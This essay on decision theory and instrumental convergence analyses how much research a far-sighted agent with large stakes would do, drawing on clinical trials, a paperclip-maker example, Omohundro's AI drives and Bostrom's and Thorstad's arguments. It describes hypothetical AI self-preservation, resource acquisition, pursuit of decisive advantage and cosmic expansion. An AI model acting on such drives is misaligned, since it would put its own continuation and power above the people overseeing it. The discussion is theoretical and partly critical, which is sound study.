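# How much knowledge long horizons and large stakes demand of an agent, whatever its goal

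## What does it mean for a goal to demand knowledge?

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different aims would want many of the same means. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed it in papers on artificial intelligence between 2008 and 2012, and argued that a capable, far-sighted agent would seek knowledge and technology to achieve almost any aim. In decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty, knowledge is also useful, but the value of further information can fall very fast. How much an agent should learn depends on how far ahead it looks and how much is at stake in its choices.

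Medical statisticians have worked on a small version of this problem since the 1960s. Suppose an established treatment succeeds in half of all patients, and doctors know nothing about a new one, so any success rate from 0 to 100% seems equally likely to them. Only a hundred people will ever need treatment. Those in a trial get the new treatment, and everyone afterwards gets whichever treatment then looks better. Stallard, Miller and colleagues (2016), in *Determination of the optimal sample size for a clinical trial*, find that nine people should enter the trial. The doctors can then expect about 60 successes among the hundred patients. With no trial they can expect 50, and with all hundred in the trial they can also expect 50, because nobody is left to benefit from the result. *N-of-1 Trials in Pediatric Oncology* describes a similar case, in which a trial randomises every patient there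 will ever be, as a "trial benefit paradox" because the patients do no better than if their doctors had guessed.

In statistics, a clinical trial's patient horizon is the number of people who stand to benefit from it, including both its participants and later patients. For coronary artery disease, nearly all of these people are outside the trial, as *Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials* (2020) points out, so learning the right answer matters far more than how the trial's own patients fare. For a rare childhood cancer, the trial may include a large share of the people affected, and learning the right answer then conflicts with doing the best for the patients in the trial.

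### What information is worth

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. The doctors' final goal is to cure patients, and evidence is an instrumental goal, which they want because it helps them do that. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) imagines agents with much stranger final goals, such as counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, calculating digits of pi or making as many paperclips as possible. A paperclip maker is a useful test case because it has no curiosity and seeks knowledge only to make more paperclips.

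Suppose such an agent must choose between two factory designs, A and B. It will build all its factories to one design and cannot rebuild them later. One design works and will yield S paperclips in total, while the other will jam and yield none. S is the stakes of the choice, meaning the size of what the decision governs, in units of the agent's own goal. The agent gives A a 60% chance of working. An agent that maximises expected utility multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability, adds up the results for each action and takes the action with the highest total. A scores 0.6S and B scores 0.4S, so the agent builds A.

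If the agent could find out for certain which design works, it would always choose correctly, and its expected result would be S. The improvement, 0.4S, is the value of perfect information. More generally, the value of information is the expected result of deciding with it minus the expected result of deciding without it, before subtracting the resources spent getting it.

Real tests are sometimes wrong. Suppose one identifies the working design 80% of the time, whichever design that is. If the result favours A, the agent's confidence in A rises from 60% to about 86%. If it favours B, the agent becomes about 73% confident in B. Either way, the agent does best to follow the result, so it is right 80% of the time instead of 60%, and the test is worth 0.2S.

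A test that is right only 55% of the time is worth nothing to the agent. A result for A raises the agent's confidence in A to about 65%, and a result for B lowers it to about 55%, which still leaves A ahead. Either result changes the agent's beliefs, but not enough to change its choice, so it builds A as it would have without the test.

Raising the stakes a millionfold multiplies the value of perfect information and of the 80% test by a million, but a single 55% test is still worth nothing. Large stakes can, however, make a batch of weak tests worth running. Three independent 55% tests are together worth about 0.012S, because three results in a row for B would change the decision. That is a tiny fraction of S, but if S is large enough, it will outweigh the resources the tests use.

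A theorem lies behind these numbers. If *e* stands for a possible result of the test and *a* for an action, the value of information is

average over *e* of [best expected utility over *a*, given *e*] − [best expected utility over *a*, with no result].

An agent that sees the result can choose a different action for each *e*, or use the same action for all of them, which is all an agent that doesn't see it can do. So the difference is never negative. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, proves this and shows that the gain is zero only when every result leads to the same act or when the agent is already certain of the result. Philosophers usually credit the theorem to I. J. Good, who published it in 1967. Frank Ramsey had sketched a version in an unpublished note in the 1920s, and Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds another forerunner in a 1931 paper by Hosiasson.

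The proof assumes that the information is free and that the agent is sure it will revise its beliefs correctly and then act on them. It also assumes that getting the information doesn't ruin the thing being investigated. Skyrms gives the example of a man in a film comedy who makes sure a match is dry by lighting it. Bostrom adds that the standard model leaves out agents who can read one another's minds and agents who value knowledge or ignorance for its own sake.

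There is also more than one way to measure the gain. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* distinguishes the rise in expected utility from the buying price, which is the most an agent would pay to know, and advises against using the utility measure to compare problems in which attitudes to risk matter. We can set the distinction aside for now when an agent values every paperclip equally.

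When gathering information takes resources, the agent has to consider the marginal value of learning, which is what one more unit would add. In *Some Bayesian Perspectives on Clinical Trials*, Sokolova, Sokolov and Polson (2026) state the rule for medicine, which is to stop enrolling patients when the expected value of the next group's data falls below the cost per patient.

### How the horizon enters

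So far S has been a lump sum. Suppose that the working design yields *s* paperclips a year for as long as the factories run, and that the agent cares less about later paperclips than about earlier ones. Its discount factor, δ, is the weight between 0 and 1 that one year's delay puts on a result. The stakes are then

S = *s* + δ*s* + δ²*s* + … = *s*/(1−δ).

At δ = 0.9 the endless stream is worth 10*s*, an example that *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) also uses. At δ = 0.99 it is worth 100*s*. The multiplier 1/(1−δ) is the effective horizon, the number of undiscounted periods that a discounted endless future is worth. In units of one year's output, the tests compare like this:

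| Information | Chance of choosing correctly | Value | Value at δ = 0.9 | Value at δ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% test | 60% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 80% test | 80% | 0.2S | 2 | 20 |
| Perfect information | 100% | 0.4S | 4 | 40 |

If the 80% test means giving up five years' output, the impatient agent should guess and the patient one should test, even though they have the same goal, beliefs and factories.

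This assumes that the agent can't rebuild. If it could switch designs without loss after one bad year, a wrong guess would lose it only that year's output, and perfect information would be worth 0.4*s* at any discount factor. A long future raises the value of knowing now only to the extent that a mistake made now would last.

A discount factor δ also means little without the length of the period it applies to. *Evaluating AI Investment Strategies* (2026) calculates an effective horizon of 100 trading days for an investor who rebalances daily with a factor of 0.99, and 20 weeks for one who rebalances weekly with a factor of 0.95. By the same formula, 1/(1−δ), an agent with a factor of 0.99 per year has an effective horizon of 100 years. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) instead defines the effective horizon as the number of periods after which the remaining share of the total discount weight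 falls within a chosen tolerance. With a tolerance of 5% and δ = 0.99, that gives 299 periods rather than 100.

Stallard and colleagues interpret the discount factor as the chance that the situation lasts another step, so an agent can discount the future without being impatient. If, with each patient, there is a 1% chance that a newer treatment will make the trial's answer obsolete, the answer will be useful for 100 patients on average. An agent that doesn't care when its paperclips are made may still have a short effective horizon if it expects to be shut down or expects its factories to become useless.

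The horizon can also determine whether a long investigation is worth starting. *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* (2026) compares a simulated agent that gives weight to reducing its own uncertainty with one that plans for reward alone. On two tasks that took several observations to solve, the agents behaved identically at a discount factor of 0.9. At 0.99, the agent that valued information succeeded more often, by 7 percentage points on one task and 22 on the other. Most of the change came between 0.95 and 0.99, as the effective horizon grew from 20 steps to 100. On a task where only one kind of observation was available, both agents succeeded at least 99% of the time at every discount factor. The exact thresholds are specific to these toy problems, but the mechanism is more general, since an investigation whose benefit comes only at the last step is worth little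 to an agent that heavily discounts that step.

### Why size matters

None of this yet explains why an agent with a thousand factories should learn more than an agent with one. The agent with a thousand has more to gain from a good design, but it also needs more resources for everything else.

Knowledge is non-rival, meaning that any number of people can use it in any number of places without using it up. Romer's *Endogenous Technological Change* (1990) made this property central to the economics of growth. His example is a firm that spends 10,000 hours of engineering time designing a hard disk drive, then builds a factory and hires 100 workers. To double its output, the firm needs a second factory and another 100 workers, but not a second design. If it had also spent 20,000 hours on a better design, it would have doubled all its inputs and tripled its output, because the improvement reaches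 every drive that either factory makes. Romer contrasts a design with the ability to add, which is tied to a person, so training a second person costs as much as training the first.

Like the disk drive, the paperclip maker's test has a fixed cost, *c*. The agent should run the test if 0.2S is greater than *c*, which it will be with enough factories or enough years. But if every factory stood in a different climate and needed its own test, a thousand factories would multiply both the benefit and the cost by a thousand, and the agent should test either all of them or none. If the cost of learning grew in proportion to the stakes, the size of the stakes wouldn't affect whether the agent should learn.

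Much real knowledge falls between these cases. *Calculating the Expected Net Benefit of Sampling for Survival Data* (Vervaart, 2024) lists the costs of a clinical trial for cancer drugs. Some are fixed, such as writing the protocol and obtaining approvals, while others rise with the number of people in the study or the time spent following them. Neither kind depends on how many people will later take the drug, but the benefit is multiplied by that number, over a period that analysts usually set at 5 to 15 years because better treatments eventually replace the old ones.

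Resolving the same uncertainty can be worth far more when the answer reaches more people. In *An economic evaluation of adaptive e-learning devices to promote weight loss*, Miners, Harris and colleagues (2012) estimated what it would be worth to the British health service to remove all doubt about whether computer programs that give dietary advice are good value for money. They call the value per patient "arguably negligible". But about 308,000 people in the UK become obese each year, and over ten years a further trial could be worth at most £37 million to £170 million, depending on how much the service will pay for a year of healthy life. Over two years, the range falls to between £8 million and £36 million.

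Larger scale justifies better information, which in turn justifies a larger scale. Wilson (1975), in *Informational Economies of Scale*, showed that the chance to buy technological information can favour large firms even where physical production has no economies of scale.

### Three claims about research

The argument that an ambitious agent would do a great deal of research can rest on any of these claims:

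- Knowledge has positive value for an agent with almost any final goal.
- The amount of knowledge worth buying grows with the agent's horizon and stakes.
- The research share, meaning the fraction of its resources that the agent puts into learning and not directly into its final goal, is large.

People often shift without noticing between three claims that need different support: that knowledge has positive value, that demand for it grows with the stakes, and that research takes a large share of an agent's resources. Knowledge has positive value if some fact the agent has the resources to learn might change one of its decisions, and an agent that would give up one paperclip for one fact already meets that standard. For demand to grow, there must also be more worth finding out, and the resources needed to learn it must rise more slowly than the stakes. A large research share requires still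 more, because an agent can acquire more knowledge every year while its spending on everything else grows even faster.

"Massive research" can mean a very large amount of learning, or learning that takes up most of what the agent has. The clinical trial shows how the two differ. For 100 patients, the best trial includes nine people, or 9% of the total. The approximate formula that Stallard and colleagues derive gives a trial of about 100 people for 10,000 patients, or 1%, and about 1,000 people for a million patients, or 0.1%. The research grows more than a hundredfold while its share of the patients shrinks, so the trial for a million patients is massive only in amount. These percentages are not a forecast for research in general, because a trial is designed to answer one fixed question, while an agent that can look for new technologies may never run out of questions.

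## Why did Omohundro and Bostrom expect almost any goal to lead to research?

Omohundro and Bostrom were both thinking of open-ended research, the kind that produces new technologies. They explained it by what an agent needs in order to do anything at all, without relying on curiosity.

### From resources to invention

In *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, from September 2007, Omohundro makes this case for an agent that maximises expected utility, as the paperclip maker does, and gives a reason to expect advanced machines to be like this. Someone who prefers being in San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley will drive around the bay forever, spending time and fuel and gaining nothing. Omohundro calls such a flaw a vulnerability. He expects that a machine able to rewrite itself will search for its vulnerabilities and remove them, and he argues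 from a theorem that an agent with none left must act as if it had a utility function and a set of probabilities.

Computing and building both physically require space, time, matter and free energy, which is energy that can do useful work. With more of these, an agent can do better at almost any goal. Omohundro derives four drives from this. An agent will try to get more out of the resources it has (efficiency), avoid destruction (self-preservation), obtain more resources (acquisition) and find new ways of turning resources into utility (creativity). *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) defines drives as tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". They needn't involve any feeling. In the talk, Omohundro adds that an agent can ignore a drive, but at an economic cost.

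Three of the four drives lead to research, though research isn't itself on the list. Efficiency gives a machine reason to improve its algorithms, to want hardware built with atomic precision, and to invent the tools for building it if nobody else has. Acquisition leads to fusion reactors and space travel. In *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence*, Omohundro (2007) expects creativity to yield new concepts, algorithms, theorems, devices and processes. He thinks the push to innovate is strongest in agents with open-ended goals.

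Omohundro's best-known illustration is a chess machine. Its makers want it to win games, but "the damn thing wants to build a spaceship", because most of the matter and energy it could use is in space. He adds that this holds "especially if their time horizon is very long". That condition matters a great deal, because a space programme takes years and wins no games in the meantime. A machine whose goal covers only this week's tournament should spend the week studying openings instead.

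Omohundro (2013) argues in *Rational agents have universal drives* that a longer horizon makes efficiency improvements more worthwhile, because an agent spends resources once to discover and install an improvement and then benefits for the rest of its life. Suppose a better search routine would take the chess machine 100 hours of computing to find and would save it an hour a day. The machine recovers those hours after 100 days. A machine that its owners will scrap next month should not look for the routine, while one with ten years ahead of it gains about 3,550 hours by finding it. Each day's delay loses an hour, so Omohundro expects agents to make such improvements quickly. He also expects the machine to seek information, and money for chess books and tutors. He lists trade, spying, break-ins and better sensors as ways for agents to get information.

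Self-improvement has the widest benefits of all. In *Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium Talk*, Omohundro (2007) points out that an agent that improves itself makes all its later actions more effective. He concludes that any sufficiently powerful AI will want to improve itself.

### The resource balance principle

The same Stanford talk contains a rule that limits how far these drives should go. Omohundro begins with two programs that share a fixed amount of memory, M. More memory makes either program faster, though each extra megabyte helps less than the one before. If another megabyte would save the first program three seconds and the second program one second, moving a megabyte from the second to the first saves about two seconds overall. It pays to keep moving memory until the next megabyte would save the same time in both places. If the first program gets x and the running times are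 T₁ and T₂, the total is lowest where

T₁′(x) = T₂′(M − x),

with each side standing for the change in running time from a little more memory.

Omohundro calls the general version the resource balance principle. An agent should divide any resource so that a little more of it would add the same expected utility in every use. For example, a body with the right proportions would gain as much from a slightly larger heart as from slightly larger lungs. He applies the rule to the time a system spends on each learning task, the effort it puts into proving each theorem, and the storage it gives each memory. Such an agent keeps memories only to improve later decisions, so it should give plenty of storage to what it learned from meeting a tiger and none to an experience that can never recur.

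If the rule governs how an agent divides its time among learning tasks, it must also govern how the agent divides its time between learning and everything else. Omohundro accepts this for thinking. He says a system has to split its resources between running its code and working out how to run it better, and at some point acting has higher expected utility than thinking further. His talk gives the example of an algorithm that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter described in 2002. It runs the best method it has found for a problem while searching for a proof that some other method is faster. The search never has to stop, but most of the running time goes to the best method found so far. On large enough problems, the algorithm takes at most about five times as long as the fastest method there is.

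A made-up example shows what the principle implies for research. A paperclip maker has 100 machines that each make 1,000 paperclips a year. It can assign some of them to research, which improves all the machines still making paperclips. The first research machine raises each one's output by 8% of its original level, the second adds another 4%, the third 2%, and the gain keeps halving.

| Machines on research | Yearly output with 100 machines | Yearly output with 1,000 machines |
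|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 1 | 106,920 | 1,078,920 |
| 3 | 110,580 | 1,136,580 |
| 4 | 110,400 | 1,145,400 |
| 7 | 107,764 | 1,150,639 |
| 8 | 106,663 | 1,150,100 |

With 100 machines, the agent should put three on research. A fourth would add 960 paperclips by improving the other 96 machines, but it would have made 1,140 itself. With 1,000 machines, a fourth research machine adds 9,960 paperclips and is well worth having, and the agent should stop at seven. With ten times as many machines, the agent should put a little over twice as many on research, so the share doing research falls from 3% to 0.7%.

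The shrinking share follows from the assumption that the gains from research halve. If they fell more slowly, the agent would assign more machines to research, and the efficiency drive is compatible with any rate of decline. Omohundro's drives give an agent a reason to do some research, but how much it should do depends on numbers that the drives don't determine.

Comparing one small step at a time can also mislead. It works for the two programs because each megabyte helps less than the last, but a half-designed fusion reactor produces no power. An agent deciding whether to begin such a project has to compare the finished reactor with whatever else it could do with the same resources. A far-sighted agent might therefore start research that looks worthless for its first ten years.

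### Better minds, better tools, more material

Bostrom reaches a similar conclusion by separate arguments about cognition, technology and resources, and he qualifies all three.

Bostrom reasons that becoming more rational and intelligent helps an agent make better decisions, which makes it more likely to achieve its goal. For similar reasons, an agent will tend to value many kinds of information. But learning takes time and effort, and knowledge takes up storage, so an agent may prefer to know less. His example is the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain.

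He also notes that an agent with reliable expert advice may need little knowledge of its own. The paperclip maker choosing between two factory designs would still gain 0.4S from learning which one works, but it has no reason to study engineering if a trustworthy engineer will tell it. Someone must still have done the research behind that advice. The exception shrinks as an agent becomes more capable, because an agent that knows more than everyone else can't get the answer from an adviser.

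Omohundro and Bostrom differ on how much effort an agent should put into making its beliefs consistent. In Omohundro's account, a machine has an incentive to remove any vulnerability it finds. Bostrom considers an agent whose probabilities are slightly inconsistent, so that a clever bookmaker could sell it a set of bets that is certain to lose money. He sees no strong reason for the agent to fix this if it never meets such a bookmaker or has a policy of not betting. Omohundro's own balance principle supports Bostrom's view here, since repairing a flaw takes resources that might be more useful elsewhere.

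Bostrom makes his strongest claim about cognition for an agent that has a fairly unbounded final goal and a chance to become the first superintelligence. Becoming first would give it a decisive advantage over everyone else, with the future of Earth-originating life and the accessible resources of the cosmos at stake. "At least in this special case", he writes, a rational agent would place a very high instrumental value on improving its own cognition. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, reaches a related conclusion about power, that instrumental convergence predicts more about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power.

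Bostrom uses "better technology" to mean, at its simplest, more efficient ways to turn given inputs into outputs the agent values. An agent that builds things would want engineering methods that let it make a wider range of structures, faster and with less material and energy. It must weigh these benefits against the resources and effort needed to obtain the technology, learn to use it and fit it in with what it already has. A technology that benefits one agent can also harm another. Mechanised looms made textile production more efficient, but the handloom weavers who opposed them may have been right that the looms were against their interests.

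A singleton, Bostrom's term for a single decision-maker with no serious rival, has no such conflict to worry about. He expects it to perfect the technologies that help it shape the world, probably including self-replicating spacecraft and some form of molecular manufacturing. Even so, Bostrom lists five reasons why a singleton might leave a technology undeveloped:

- It foresees no use for the technology.
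- Development would cost too much relative to the expected benefit, for instance because the singleton has a very high discount rate.
- One of its final values forbids that line of development.
- It isn't sure of remaining stable, and the technology could help rebels or make a collapse worse.
- It has made a binding commitment not to develop the technology.

Bostrom also observes that a singleton lacks one of the present-day reasons to develop technology, which is to keep up in an arms race.

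Bostrom's argument about resources goes furthest towards showing that an agent would act on an enormous scale. Once an agent has built one spacecraft that can copy itself, it can settle much of the observable universe with little further effort. Acquiring more resources is then worthwhile even if the benefit is small. In his example, even a superintelligence that cares only about what happens on its home planet would have reason to harvest distant matter, which it could use to build computers that work out better ways to run the planet and defences to protect it. Because acquiring more takes less and less effort, Bostrom thinks this could go on indefinitely despite steeply declining returns, and he argues that exponential discounting needn't stop it. Expansion may often not be worth the effort for an agent that can't travel through space so easily, or for one whose rivals got there first.

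### From useful to pursued

In his statement of instrumental convergence, Bostrom writes that some things would help with a wide range of final goals, "implying" that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, calls the first claim Goal Realization and the second Goal Pursuit, and thinks they need separate arguments. *AI prediction case study 5* had earlier made a similar distinction about Omohundro's thesis. It finds strong evidence for the weaker claim that a generic AI design could end up with Omohundro's drives, and treats the claim that it very likely would as a separate matter.

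Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. Agents have several goals and won't always sacrifice the rest for one of them. Even an agent that does pursue something may pursue only a modest amount of it. Thorstad hopes to be paid every month, few people rob banks, and very few try to take over the world. The argument that AI will disempower humanity needs a third claim, which he calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: that a wide range of agents would pursue such things to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. He examines leading arguments for this claim and finds none strong enough.

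Thorstad's distinctions are about power, but they can be extended to knowledge. The easiest claim to defend is that knowledge would help with almost any goal, since free information never lowers the expected result for an agent that uses it well. It is less certain that agents would pursue knowledge. Thorstad's doubt about whether agents would pursue power comes from their other goals, but even an agent with only one goal might not pursue knowledge, because research uses resources that could serve that goal directly.

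Scruples probably limit learning less than they limit bank robbery, because most ways of finding things out harm nobody. Thorstad's paper quotes an exception from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who imagines a superintelligence with the goal of curing cancer as quickly as possible. It gives tumours to every living person to test millions of compounds at once. Thorstad described the goal to GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model that he calls far from the best, and asked whether it would do this. It refused and gave moral reasons. Unlike Russell's imagined machine, then, a system can recognise values its instructions left out. The refusal is weaker evidence of how a system would behave if it were running the experiments itself.

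As with power, the question is how much knowledge an agent would seek. People usually check a timetable before a train journey without studying railway engineering, even though it could help if the train broke down. To show that agents would do massive research, one has to explain why they would keep learning once they had the basic information they needed to act.

Formal work has focused on how useful resources and options are. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares describe Omohundro's and Bostrom's arguments as intuitively compelling but "primarily philosophical", and look for a mathematical basis. Thorstad focuses on a theorem that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021, about an agent that moves between states, each with its own reward. In one example, the agent can shut down, which leaves it in a single state forever, or enter one of two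 rooms where it can keep moving around. Turner and colleagues treat each way of rearranging the rewards among the states as a different goal, and show that entering a room is best under at least as many arrangements as shutting down is.

We can't use this theorem to work out how much an agent should give up for a discovery, even though an invention lets an agent reach states it couldn't reach before. The agent in the theorem already has a complete map of its world, so it has nothing to find out, and it can enter the larger room as easily as the smaller one. Thorstad also questions what counting options shows. Suppose we replace the shutdown state with a large network of harmless states in which the agent only counts sheep. The same method then implies that most goals favour entering that network and staying there. If a sensible agent would treat counting sheep as much the same as being switched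 off, the number of options can't be what matters. Likewise, a book of ten thousand new knots gives a paperclip maker ten thousand new options, but the paperclip maker has no reason to give up any paperclips for it.

### The case a defender can still make

A defender of Omohundro and Bostrom can accept all of this about agents in general and still defend their claim for a special case. Suppose an agent has one open-ended goal, no scruples and no rival, and maximises expected utility. Thorstad notes that the last of these assumptions may not be obvious. But if it holds, the agent will do any research whose expected benefit exceeds that of every other use of the same resources, so showing that research is the most useful option is enough to show that the agent will pursue it.

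Scale can then explain how much research the agent does. Suppose the agent holds one planet and expects eventually to hold a billion like it. A discovery that makes every planet 1% more productive is worth as much as ten million extra planets. If research at home could find it, the agent could devote the whole planet to the search and still come out far ahead, as long as it doesn't discount the future much and the search doesn't delay its expansion too long. Its research share would be close to 100% for a while. The balance principle would allow this, because almost no other use of the planet would add as much.

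An agent can have a use for vast resources even if its goal is limited. In Bostrom's example, a superintelligence that cares only about its home planet still has uses for the rest of the universe. He also argues that an agent that wants just 32 paperclips might keep checking that it had made them properly. Both cases depend on the agent giving up little or nothing it cares about when it makes the extra effort.

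This is a good argument that some agents would do an enormous amount of research, but it requires a discovery left to make and a reason to make it before expanding, as well as a large future. If the agent could send improved designs to its distant planets later, it could settle them first and use their resources for research too. It would go without the improvements in the meantime, but it could still replace the old designs later.

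Bostrom's point that additional resources take less and less effort to acquire is also harder to apply to knowledge than to matter. When a self-replicating spacecraft reaches another star, it can build the next craft to the same design, so the thousandth takes no more work to invent than the second. Repeating a discovery adds nothing, because the original can already be used everywhere. The next discovery has to be different, and it may be harder to find.

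## How quickly does more evidence on a fixed choice lose its value?

When an agent knows its options and only has to find out which is best, further evidence usually loses its value fast. For example, the paperclip maker choosing between two factory designs can gain at most S, the output of the working design, by learning for certain which one works. The total value of all the observations it could ever make can't exceed S, so most of them must be worth very little.

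Moscarini and Smith (2002), in *The Law of Large Demand for Information*, worked out how little additional evidence is worth. Their agent picks one action from a finite list, and the world is in one of a finite number of states. Before choosing, the agent can buy a batch of independent observations at a fixed price each. Moscarini and Smith had in mind cases where an observation costs little compared with what is at stake, such as safety tests on cars and aircraft or the final phase of a drug trial.

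### How fast the risk of a mistake falls

Suppose the paperclip maker thinks designs A and B are equally likely to be the one that works. It can run a test machine and take readings, which average +½ if A is the one that works and −½ if B is, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. A single reading of 0.3 favours A only weakly, because a reading at least that high would still occur about one time in five if B is the one that works.

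Each reading shifts the balance of evidence by the logarithm of how many times more likely that reading is under A than under B. With these numbers, the logarithm equals the reading itself, so the agent can add up its readings and build A if the total is above zero.

If A is the working design, the total of *n* readings averages *n*/2, with a standard deviation of √*n*. The agent builds the wrong factory only if the total falls below zero, which is √*n*/2 standard deviations below its average. The chance of a mistake is 16% with 4 readings (one standard deviation), 2.3% with 16 readings (two), and about 1 in 3.5 million with 100 readings (five).

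The same thing happens with other kinds of evidence. Moscarini and Smith use the theory of large deviations, the branch of probability that deals with how rarely an average strays far from its expected value. They describe each source of evidence by a single number,

ρ = the smallest value, for *t* between 0 and 1, of ∫ *f*<sub>A</sub>(*x*)<sup>*t*</sup> *f*<sub>B</sub>(*x*)<sup>1−*t*</sup> d*x*,

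where *f*<sub>A</sub> and *f*<sub>B</sub> are the probability densities of a reading in the two states. The integral measures how much the two densities overlap. If both states produce the same readings, ρ is 1 and the source is useless, and the less they overlap, the closer ρ comes to 0. For independent observations the overlaps multiply, so a batch of *n* has an overlap of ρⁿ. In the example the smallest value comes at *t* = ½, and ρ = e^(−1/8), or about 0.88.

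Moscarini and Smith prove that, for large *n*, the gap between the expected result with perfect information and the expected result with *n* observations is approximately

*c*ρⁿ/√*n*,

where *c* depends on the agent's starting beliefs and grows in proportion to the stakes. The next observation closes a fraction 1 − ρ of that gap, so its marginal value also shrinks roughly as ρⁿ. In the example, each reading adds at least 12% less than the one before.

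An agent should keep buying until the next observation would add less than its price, *p*. Because the value falls exponentially, the number it buys grows only with the logarithm of the stakes:

*n* ≈ ln(S/*p*) / ln(1/ρ).

Multiplying the stakes by a million makes every reading a million times more valuable. The natural logarithm of a million is about 13.8, and each extra reading takes off ⅛, so it takes about 111 more readings to bring the marginal value back down to the price. The √*n* in the formula makes the true figure slightly lower. If a reading costs the agent one paperclip, the exact results are:

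| Stakes, in paperclips | Readings worth taking | Chance of building the wrong design | Share of the stakes spent on readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 24 | 1 in 140 | 2.4% |
| 1 million | 75 | 1 in 134,000 | 0.0075% |
| 1 billion | 128 | 1 in 130 million | 0.000013% |
| 1 trillion | 182 | 1 in 131 billion | 0.00000002% |

In every row, the agent stops when its remaining expected loss from a mistake is between seven and eight paperclips. Even with a trillion paperclips at stake, an agent that has taken its 182 readings should not give up ten paperclips to learn the answer for certain.

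The number of extra tests that higher stakes justify depends a good deal on how accurate each test is. A test that is right 80% of the time, whichever design works, has a ρ of 0.8, and a millionfold rise in the stakes justifies about 62 more tests. For a test that is right only 55% of the time, ρ is 0.995 and the figure is about 2,750. So once an agent is buying many observations, it buys fewer from a good source than from a poor one at the same price, because it needs fewer to settle the matter.

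Adding more possible states doesn't change the rule either, as long as there are finitely many. Suppose that readings average 0, 1 or 10 depending on the state, and that a different action is best in each. A few readings are enough to tell whether the average is 10. Nearly all the remaining risk is confusing 0 with 1, so the value of further readings depends on that pair alone. Moscarini and Smith prove that in general, with enough observations, the two states that are hardest to tell apart determine ρ for the whole problem, whatever the agent believed at the start and whatever it wants.

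This result is a strong reason to expect a far-sighted agent to stop investigating early. An agent with a trillion times more at stake than another might need only a few hundred more readings. But the result assumes a fixed gap between the states, and it describes what happens after many observations, which can be quite different from what happens in the first few.

### When a little evidence is worth nothing

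Suppose the paperclip maker starts 90% confident in design A. It will now switch to B only if its readings add up to less than about −2.2. A single reading rarely goes that low, so the first is worth only 0.0013S. The second adds 0.0078S and the third 0.0104S, because several readings together are more likely to make the agent switch. From the fourth onwards, each adds less than the one before.

If readings cost one paperclip each, this agent should take none when fewer than about 126 paperclips are at stake. Just above that level it should take six at once, at a cost of nearly 5% of the stakes. Keppo, Moscarini and Smith (2005), in *The Demand for Information*, find the same general pattern when there are two possible states and the agent can buy evidence in any quantity. The marginal value of evidence starts at zero, rises to a peak and then falls exponentially. As the price rises, demand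 drops suddenly to zero, and the smallest purchase worth making costs on average more than 2.5% of the stakes.

The economists Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1984 that a very small amount of information can have a marginal value of zero. In that case, since larger amounts are worth something, the value of information must rise at an increasing rate over some range. Radner and Stiglitz concluded that agents will not buy information in small quantities and will tend to specialise in producing it.

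The single 55% test was worthless because it could never change the paperclip maker's choice between its two designs. A little evidence can also be worth almost nothing when an agent can adjust its action by any amount. The evidence then leads to a small adjustment, and close to the best action a small adjustment hardly changes the result.

*Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information* (Chade and Schlee, 2001) gives the example of a firm that learns about its customers by changing its price. Sales reveal nothing about normal demand when the price is so high that only a few erratic buyers remain. If the firm lowers the price from there by θ, its sales are θ times the strength of demand, plus random noise. Doubling θ doubles the signal but not the noise, which is as informative as four times as many observations. The firm therefore learns almost nothing useful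 from a very small price cut, which may be worse than no cut at all.

Chade and Schlee also show how easily the effect disappears. An agent that is indifferent between two actions gains from the slightest hint, since any hint breaks the tie. That is why the paperclip maker with even odds gains most from its first reading. Evidence that usually reveals nothing but is occasionally conclusive is also valuable from the start. If a geologist has a one in a thousand chance of finding out for certain where the ore lies, that chance is worth a thousandth of the full answer. And in some models where a consumer takes noisy readings of a product's quality before deciding how much to buy, even the first reading is worth something.

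Chade and Schlee argue that the zero marginal value of information at the start is not an accident of whether information is measured by the size of a price cut or the number of readings, because changing the units also changes the cost per unit. If the first penny off the price loses a firm some profit and teaches it almost nothing, the cut is not worth making, whatever the units. *A tight sufficient condition for Radner-Stiglitz nonconcavity in the value of information* gives a condition for the zero that depends only on how the evidence behaves near the point of no information, not on what the agent wants.

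An agent that can design its own experiments can avoid the problem. *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information* (Whitmeyer, 2024) measures information by how far the agent should expect its beliefs to move, and lets the agent pick the most useful experiment of any given size. The agent can then choose a small chance of a conclusive test over a weak test, so the first unit of information always has positive value. If an adversary picks the experiment, the first unit is almost always worthless. Randomizing whether to run a test makes the value curve smoother, but it doesn't make evidence less expensive. If a conclusive test costs more than it is worth, so does a 1% chance of running it at 1% of the cost.

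A more serious exception occurs at the other end of the scale. Chade and Schlee construct a case in which every additional observation is worth more than the last. An agent chooses the size of a project, and each unit yields a benefit of 2. In one state of the world, costs rise with the square of the project's size, and in the other there are no costs. The more confident the agent becomes that there are no costs, the bigger it should build, without limit. The expected net benefit grows exponentially with the number of observations.

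As the example shows, the exponential decline depends on there being finitely many states and actions. There is then a best possible result, which limits the total value of information, so its marginal value must eventually fall. Real resources also limit the total value, but that limit may be very high. Until an agent gets near it, evidence about how far to scale up a project need not lose value exponentially, as evidence about which of two factories to build does.

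### When the options may be almost equally good

The readings in the paperclip example were useful because the two states produced averages one standard deviation apart. Halving that distance quadruples the number of readings needed. If the averages were only a tenth of a standard deviation apart, a millionfold rise in the stakes would justify about 11,000 more readings instead of 111. An agent often doesn't know how far apart its options are, and the difference might be arbitrarily small.

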